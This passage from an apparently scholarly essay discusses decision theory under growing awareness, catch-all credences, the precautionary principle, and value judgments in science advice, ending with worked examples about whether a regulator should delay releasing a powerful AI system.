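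A defender of the rule can reply that in each example the person first becomes aware of something and keeps the old ratios, then changes them in a separate step of ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that nothing prompts the second step. The film-goer gets no new evidence after she thinks of the language level, so she would have to revise her credences spontaneously, and the only reason to suppose that she does is to save the rule. This answer is convincing for the film but less clearly so for the party, because the friend's suggestion might itself be evidence. But if the man had thought of the party by himself, he would still have been right to become less sure that there was an affair.

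Another defence is that the film-goer already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a thriller all along, so she is only correcting a mistake. They reply that she had most of what she needed for the inference but could not make it until she thought of the language level.

### A weaker rule, and a coin

Perhaps only part of the old picture has to stay fixed. After the tenant thinks of the sale, her credences on the assumption that the landlord does not sell could still match her old ones. Steele and Stefánsson call this rule Awareness Rigidity:

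P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

T* means, roughly, "things are as I used to assume". More exactly, it is the narrowest proposition in her new view that covers every possibility she used to recognise. For the tenant, it is that the flat stays available at some rent. The rule works for the surprise party, because it constrains only what the man should think if one of his old explanations is right. It fails for the film, because the refinement there splits every possibility and adds none, so T* is still certain and the rule forbids any change.

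The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives another counterexample to it. Someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose she gives Stonehenge a credence of 0.1.

| | Heads | Lion | Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| After, following Awareness Rigidity | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
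| After, keeping the coin fair | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

She used to take "heads or lion" for granted. Awareness Rigidity requires her credence in a lion, given heads or lion, to stay at 0.5. Her credences in heads and in a lion must therefore stay equal, which lowers her credence that a fair coin will land heads. The sensible response is to take the whole 0.1 from the lion. Her credence in a lion, given heads or lion, is then 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

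Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general conservative rule governs awareness growth. Such a rule would need a boundary between the credences that new awareness affects and those it doesn't affect, and they find no clear boundary. The ratios between the old credences often stay the same. For example, a possible sale gives the tenant no reason to change her mind about whether the neighbours in a new flat will be noisy. But she has to judge in each case whether the new possibility is relevant.

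They acknowledge that they have considered only two rules, and they leave open whether Awareness Rigidity might hold for pure expansion. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) tried to repair the theory by extending the original model so that discovering a new consequence can rule out states that the person had thought possible. De Canson (2024) notes in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that Mahtani, Richard Pettigrew and Joe Roussos all argue that whether Reverse Bayesianism holds depends heavily on how one represents awareness growth. The three draw different conclusions from this, and Pettigrew rejects the rule.

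Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, distinguishes two stages, a change in the set of possibilities and the extension of a person's beliefs to the new set. He argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule like Reverse Bayesianism for the second. The coin case supports his argument. If Stonehenge is a third outcome alongside heads and lion, it seems natural to keep heads and lion equally likely, but if it is a kind of tails, the ratio to keep is that of heads to tails. The film case is harder to handle this way, because it is obvious which possibilities have split and the ratio changes anyway.

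### Planning for a surprise

A person can often tell that she has probably missed something, because she is doing something new or complicated and has missed things in similar situations before. The main example in *Beyond Uncertainty* is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in a similar way, but nobody has tried geoengineering on the scale needed to counter climate change, and it may have side effects that nobody has thought of yet.

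Steele and Stefánsson do use a subjective catch-all for someone in this position. It stands for the possibilities she suspects she has missed and might later be able to describe, which may be far fewer than those she has actually missed. They see it as an ordinary, if very abstract, proposition. For example, a commuter deciding whether to cycle can weigh the chance of "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies.

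The book gives no numbers for the geoengineering decision, so suppose a policy-maker has these credences and utilities:

| | Cooling, mild side effects (0.6) | Cooling, severe smog (0.2) | Subjective catch-all (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | 2 | −50 | −3.6 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She prefers to deploy under every contingency she can name, and if those were the only ones, deploying would have an expected utility of 8. She still maximises expected utility by declining, so her caution needs no special decision rule. An observer who knew her other probabilities and utilities could infer from her refusal that, under the catch-all, she rates deploying at least 32 units below refraining.

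Only that difference matters. Refraining could also have unforeseen consequences, since the planet would go on warming. If she scored both options at −50 under the catch-all, she would deploy. The book also points out a limit to the method. If she suspects that every contingency she can name will split along some dimension she has not thought of, she has no fully described cases to compare with the rest.

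### Deferring to a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson find no general rule for responding to awareness growth, but they defend one for anticipating it, called Awareness Reflection. It requires a person's present credences to equal the average of the credences she might have after becoming more aware but learning nothing else, weighted by how likely she thinks each future state of mind is. They argue informally that if her later self will be just as rational and well informed as she is now, and more aware, she has no reason to disagree with it.

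For example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach thinks the weather could be sunny or cloudy, but suspects she has left out a possibility. She has not thought of mist. She thinks that once she works out what she has missed, she is equally likely to end up with either of two sets of credences.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Later, first possibility | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
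| Later, second possibility | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Her later credences in sun average 0.4, as do those in cloud, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is certain to break Reverse Bayesianism, because she now thinks sun and cloud equally likely and will later think one of them three times as likely as the other. Anyone who plans to follow Reverse Bayesianism will also satisfy Awareness Reflection, because she treats the surprise as a refinement of her catch-all and expects none of her present credences to change. Awareness Reflection is therefore the weaker rule, since it allows someone to foresee large changes as long as they balance out.

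The formal argument is a Dutch book. Steele and Stefánsson use four bets, but a simpler version has the same structure. Suppose her credence in sun is 0.45 today, but she expects it to become either 0.6 or 0.2, with equal chance, when her awareness grows. She will pay 45 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is sunny, and 20 cents for a bet that pays 40 cents if her credence drops to 0.2. After her awareness grows, the bookmaker buys back the first bet at a price equal to her new credence. If that credence is 0.6, she gets 60 cents for the first bet and nothing from the second. If it is 0.2, she gets 20 cents for the first and 40 cents from the second. Either way, she has paid 65 cents and received 60.

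This argument has two main conditions. The agent must be able to specify the credences she might end up with and say how likely each is, though she need not know what she will become aware of. She must also be certain that nothing except her awareness will change. A mind-altering drug would violate that condition, and so might an experience that transforms how she thinks. The beach case can meet both conditions, but geoengineering probably can't, so the argument gives the rule least support in decisions where people have most reason to expect surprises. A policy-maker could hardly list her possible future credences about geoengineering, and deployment would bring her new evidence along with new awareness. Steele and Stefánsson also suggest that experimenting on a planetary scale might transform the values of the global community.

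They defend a similar rule for preferences. If the beach-goer predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she knows what the missing weather is, she should not prefer the beach now. Otherwise she would pay today to stop herself changing her mind, which means paying to act on less information. Likewise, if the policy-maker predicts that greater awareness alone will turn her against deployment, she should not favour deployment now. Her attitudes to the catch-all must already reflect her worries about the unknown. But the book assumes precise credences. Seamus Bradley and Steele had earlier accepted that someone with imprecise credences may sometimes rationally pay to avoid free evidence, and it is hard to see why free awareness should be different.

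### Where the catch-all gets its numbers

The policy-maker's decision depends on the 0.2 credence and the −50 value in the catch-all column. If she keeps the −50 and keeps the odds between the named contingencies at three to one, she should deploy only if her credence in the catch-all is below about 14%, so she needs some basis for that credence.

Several philosophers have doubted that a person could assign a probability to a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses is true. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue that a catch-all has no content beyond this, so the usual grounds for assigning a probability do not apply. De Canson replies that a person can have evidence about a proposition without knowing what it contains. Someone who is given a wrapped book may have considered only novels and poetry. If she knows that the friend who gave it to her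 loves experimental writing, she can reasonably think it is probably neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can be confident that the true theory has not yet been formulated. Many propositions with clear content are also just as hard to assign a probability to.

This reply seems right, but de Canson goes further than Steele and Stefánsson. In standard Bayesian theory, anyone who has a credence in "novel or poetry" also has one in its negation. If the space of possibilities is fixed, that negation is already a catch-all, so everyone with an incomplete list has a catch-all, whether or not they expect a surprise. All awareness growth is then refinement, which means learning to draw finer distinctions.

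This is simpler than a theory in which the whole set of possibilities changes, but it attributes a credence in "something else" to a tenant who has never suspected that her list was incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson allow that rationality might require such a credence, but they do not want to build that requirement into the model. The film example counts against Reverse Bayesianism either way, because it involves only refinement.

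The two sides disagree much less about people who do expect surprises. Steele and Stefánsson think that the policy-maker can use what she already knows to evaluate the catch-all. She may give it a negative utility, for instance, because the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies have disrupted nature and society. They resist Karni and Vierø's 2017 suggestion that a person's evaluation of a catch-all reflects how much she likes being surprised. That suggestion might fit a visitor to an arts festival, who goes partly to discover artists she has never heard of, but it is a poor guide to decisions about changing the atmosphere.

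*Beyond Uncertainty* gives examples of both harmful and beneficial surprises, so the historical record is less decisive than this suggests. Early industrialists did not foresee that their methods would change the climate. But most people in the late 1960s did not foresee that connecting computers would lead to pocket-sized devices with access to most of human knowledge, and Iceland's planners overlooked one of the best reasons for the choice they made. The policy-maker's estimate will depend on whether she compares geoengineering with new technology in general or with deliberate interventions in nature, such as Australia's releases of animals to control pests, some of which did harm. The theory does not specify which comparison she should use. Past surprises may also help her estimate roughly how often people miss something important, but they are less useful for estimating how bad the worst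 surprise could be.

She could instead give the catch-all a range of credences. If the range is 0.05 to 0.3 and the utility is still −50, the expected utility of deploying ranges from 5.1 down to −9.4. Under maximin expected utility, she should decline, while Levi's more permissive rule allows either choice. Steele and Stefánsson would be very surprised if rationality required imprecise credences here, whereas de Canson thinks imprecise catch-alls deserve more attention. A range suits such limited evidence better, but the choice then depends even more on the decision rule, and the utility of −50 is no easier to justify.

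She can also try to shrink the catch-all before she decides. In scenario planning, people pick the few factors that matter most, such as population and technological change for future emissions, and combine their extreme values to cover as wide a range of futures as they can. Steele and Stefánsson interpret this as an attempt to reach the point where later discoveries add detail but barely change the ranking of the options. They add that it can fail because awareness may still grow in ways nobody anticipated.

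## Precaution, scientific advice and catastrophic risk from AI

Governments also have to act before they know everything that might go wrong, and many have endorsed a precautionary principle for such cases. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations Earth Summit. They agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they would not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

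Some critics call the principle vacuous. Hardly anyone thinks a government must be certain of a danger before acting on it, and an expected-utility maximiser will take precautions against a 10% chance of disaster. Stronger versions, which forbid anything that might cause serious harm, seem inconsistent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that there are risks on all sides, so anyone who tried to guard against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. Banning a pesticide that might cause cancer, for example, might also ruin a harvest. Others complain that the principle is too conservative about risk.

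Steele (2006) argues in *The precautionary principle* that the principle is valuable because it emphasises parts of good decision-making that lie outside formal decision theory and that people often neglect. She reads it as guidance on how to set up a decision problem, which does not change the standard rules for solving it. On this reading, a decision-maker should compare each act with the feasible alternatives and include every potential outcome, even if its probability is unclear or the science behind it is unsettled.

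The conservationist with the moth did neither. Suppose she now includes the possibility that the moth will eat native plants, and the option of a chemical spray that targets the cactus.

| | Moth would eat the cactus (0.8) | Moth would leave it alone (0.1) | Moth would eat native plants (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 10 | −1 | −100 | −2.1 |
| Keep uprooting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
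| Spray | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Releasing the moth was clearly the best option before and is now the worst, although she is still maximising expected utility.

This reading answers Sunstein's objection well. Doing nothing is one of the rows in the table, with risks of its own, so the principle no longer forbids everything. But the principle may still be vacuous, because two people who agree on the whole table will get no further advice from it. Steele can reply that people rarely start with a complete table, and Sunstein grants that the principle might draw attention to neglected problems. She also gives the principle some ethical content, since she thinks it appeals to the ideals of sustainable development when people decide how much outcomes matter and who bears the burden of proof.

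Other philosophers think the principle should be a decision rule. Daniel Steel (not to be confused with Katie Steele) defends it as a distinct alternative to cost-benefit analysis, according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) restricts maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, to conditions he takes from John Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that the rule does not apply to every imaginable danger.

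His rule has the advantage that it can be applied even when people can't agree on a probability. But when his conditions hold, maximizing expected utility will usually lead to the same choice. If the risky option offers a gain of 1 and a possible loss of 1,000, it has the higher expected utility only if the probability of the loss is below about 0.1%. Someone who thinks the probability might be that low may also doubt that the threat is realistic. So the rule seems to add little to a well-constructed table, and Steele's more modest reading looks sufficient for most cases.

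### How advisers choose their words

A burden of proof reflects a judgment about which mistake would be worse. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid such judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, she should want better evidence that a drug is free of toxins than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

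Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. A scientist who tests a buckle, for example, does not know whether it will hold up someone's trousers or be all that stops a climber from falling. Winsberg notes in *Managing Values in Science* (2024) that Jeffrey still saw "great practical difficulties" in settling on a probability without making value judgments.

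In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but revives his conclusion by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results. An adviser who never declares a hypothesis true may still have to fit her uncertainty into standard categories, such as "medium" or "high" confidence. *Science advice* (Blessenohl and Sarikaya 2022) quotes Steele's explanation that such an adviser would have to guess which policy each report would lead to, and consider how that policy would turn out if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

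This can happen with the likelihood scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. On that scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. Suppose an adviser thinks the probability that a chemical is toxic is about two-thirds, but cannot say which side of the 66% boundary it falls on. She expects the government to ban the chemical if she reports "likely" and to leave it on sale otherwise.

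| | Expected cost of reporting "likely" | Expected cost of reporting "about as likely as not" |
|---|---|---|
| A missed danger costs 4, a needless ban costs 1 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| A missed danger costs 1, a needless ban costs 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Two advisers with the same evidence could therefore use different words because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

Rudner's fallback argument was that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right probability. Jeffrey's supporters can answer that having a credence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Steele completes Rudner's argument by distinguishing private from public decisions. Someone can have a credence privately without deciding anything, but reporting it to a government is an act with consequences.

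*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) responds to Rudner and his modern successor Heather Douglas, though not to Steele. Betz argues that advisers can weaken their claims until no serious doubt remains. They can give a range, report what follows from several assumptions, or say only that an outcome is consistent with current knowledge. Douglas had objected that an estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgment. Betz replies that some hedged claims are as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, and that relying on them requires no moral judgment. He cites IPCC guidance that authors should give a probability distribution only when their understanding supports one, and should say so when they understand a process poorly.

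Betz's advice would help with the chemical. If the format allows, the adviser can report a probability between 50% and 80% and avoid choosing a side. But she still has to choose how wide to make the range. A range of 10% to 95% is very safe but nearly useless, while 64% to 68% is informative but could easily be wrong. Betz would have her widen it until it is as secure as the claim about plutonium. That sets a standard but does not show that meeting it is worth the lost information. He acknowledges that very cautious advice might do harm in some settings, and wants more research on this. Steele's conclusion seems right wherever an adviser has to trade informativeness against the risk of error, though careful hedging can make the value judgment much smaller.

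The IPCC has faced this choice. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* describes how the panel's 2007 report called it "likely" that warming under each emissions scenario would fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the leading models. This range was often wider than the 90% probability ranges in individual studies. The panel allowed for uncertainties that the studies had left out, but did not explain in detail how it had settled on the range. Parker argues that broad categories make an estimate less sensitive to how the models are built, because a small change in the results usually leaves the estimate in the same category. Near a boundary between categories, however, a small change can alter the word that policy-makers read.

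Even if advisers do make value judgments, it may be wrong for them to rely on their own values. Blessenohl and Sarikaya object that this gives scientists undemocratic influence. A campaigner who persuades a minister to care more about wildlife changes the minister's values openly, whereas a scientist who says "high confidence" because she favours regulation changes the policy without changing the minister's values. The minister can hardly ignore scientists altogether. Disclosing the scientist's values would not help much, because the minister would not know how to correct for their effect on her advice.

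They propose that advisers should say whatever will bring the policy-maker's credences closest to their own. This rule is good for most cases but would not settle the case of the chemical. If the policy-maker reads each term as the middle of its range, "likely" means 83% and "about as likely as not" means about 50%, both about 17 percentage points from the adviser's credence. She could explain herself more fully, but if the format allows only the two terms, she has almost no reason to prefer either on grounds of accuracy.

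Advisers also do more than report probabilities. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, builds on Steele's paper by examining how scientists help decide which problems deserve attention and which policies are available. Speakers at the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting, made a related argument against Jeffrey that even scientists who report only credences shape a decision, because they help choose its options, states and outcomes, and sometimes its utilities. This matters for Steele's account of precaution because it makes setting up the decision table the most important step. An adviser who leaves the spray out of the conservationist's table affects her choice more than one who changes a probability from 0.8 to 0.75.

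### What Steele has written that bears on AI

Steele does not appear to have published a paper on catastrophic risk from AI. Her most direct public comments are in *Longtermism* (Steele 2022), a short article for *The Conversation* about the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. She thinks dismissing the view would be a mistake, because even people who reject its answers still face the hard questions it raises.

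Steele mentions AI as one of several speculative threats. The philosopher William MacAskill, who coined the term "longtermism", suggested that AI might enable a tyranny that nobody could escape. Steele calls such scenarios conceivable but sees "a real danger in getting carried away with sci-fi thrills". She writes that it matters more whether and how people can change the probability of a threat. She finds it quite plausible that building solidarity and strengthening shared institutions would prepare the world better for future threats, "however surprising they turn out to be", than projects aimed at particular disasters.

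She also considers whether a 1% chance of helping a trillion future people is better than certainly helping a billion people today. The gamble would help 10 billion people in expectation, so a simple expected-value calculation favours it. Many people would object to gambling with lives, and Steele treats the right amount of risk aversion as an open question. She also asks how much authority any such prediction has. She ends the article by distinguishing what is possible from what should affect actual choices, and by pointing to climate change and biodiversity loss as urgent threats that people already understand well. She neither dismisses catastrophic risk from AI nor says how much priority it deserves. The article appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it may not reflect her current view of the technology.

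*Beyond Uncertainty* has a looser connection to AI. ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project helped fund Steele's research for it. In the introduction, Steele and Stefánsson discuss carbon capture and storage, which removes carbon dioxide and typically stores it underground. They write that because this technology is new and radical, the history of innovation suggests it could have consequences nobody has thought of. The same reasoning seems to apply to advanced AI, but they do not draw that conclusion there.

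### Releasing a powerful system

The following example uses the subjective catch-all from Steele's work with Stefánsson, but the example is not hers. A regulator must decide whether to let a company release a powerful AI system now or make it wait for a year of testing. In every case she can foresee, including some that go badly, release is 10 units better than delay. She gives a credence of 0.05 to the catch-all, which stands for whatever she suspects she has missed.

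If release is worse than delay by *D* units under the catch-all, release has an expected advantage of (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × *D*), so delay is better if *D* is more than 190. For any credence *c* in the catch-all, the threshold is 10(1 − *c*)/*c*.

| Credence in the catch-all | Delay is better if release is worse there by more than |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 990 |
| 0.001 | 9,990 |

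At a credence of 0.05, release has to be 19 times as bad in the unforeseen cases as it is good in the foreseen ones. That is a high threshold for an ordinary product but a low one if the unforeseen cases include the deaths of millions of people. As with geoengineering, she has little evidence for either number. If she uses a range of credences instead, the choice may depend on her decision rule.

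Steele's advice to compare feasible alternatives may help more than a new decision rule. Suppose *D* is 300 and the credence is 0.05, so release scores −5.5 against delay. The regulator could instead allow a small group of users to try the system under supervision. If this gains 6 units over delay in the foreseen cases and loses 60 under the catch-all, it scores (0.95 × 6) − (0.05 × 60) = 2.7, which is better than release or delay. The company may know better than the regulator whether such a trial is feasible, which would give its scientists considerable influence over the decision.

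Delay can have unforeseen consequences too. A less careful developer might release a similar system first, or people might miss the chance to learn from a weaker system before a stronger one arrives. Once she has named these possibilities, she should move them out of the catch-all, but others like them may remain. Suppose she splits the 0.05 into 0.03 for surprises that make release worse by 500 units and 0.02 for surprises that make delay worse by 600. Release then has an expected advantage of 9.5 − 15 + 12 = 6.5. If the second group makes delay worse by only 200 units, the figure is −1.5 and delay is better. Pointing to unknown possibilities therefore doesn't support either side. Someone arguing for caution has to explain why the surprises from release are more likely or worse than those from delay.

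One such reason is that delay usually leaves more options open. The regulator can still allow release next year, but once the company publishes the system's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. This reason is weaker when the company can withdraw the system after release, or when a competitor is close behind.

In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do the most good impartially, over the whole future, are unaware of so many consequences that they often cannot say which of two acts is better. His argument would count against confident precaution as much as against confident release. The problem seems less serious for a regulator mainly concerned with the next few decades, since fewer unforeseen effects have time to build up, but she could not ignore it if she gave great weight to human extinction.

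The strongest calls for caution about AI do not depend on the unknown in this way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development. They specify the disaster and give it a high probability, so anyone who accepts their premises can favour a halt without a precautionary principle or a catch-all. Their case therefore depends on whether they are right about how such systems would behave.

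Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread more gradually, argue against drastic restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that attempts to confine powerful AI to a few developers would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would leave society more fragile if a safeguard failed. A regulator following Steele's 2006 advice would have to take these possible harms of restriction into account. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Their proposal resembles Steele's suggestion about shared institutions, because both are meant to help with dangers that nobody has predicted. But resilience helps only if people survive the first shock and have time to respond, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they would.
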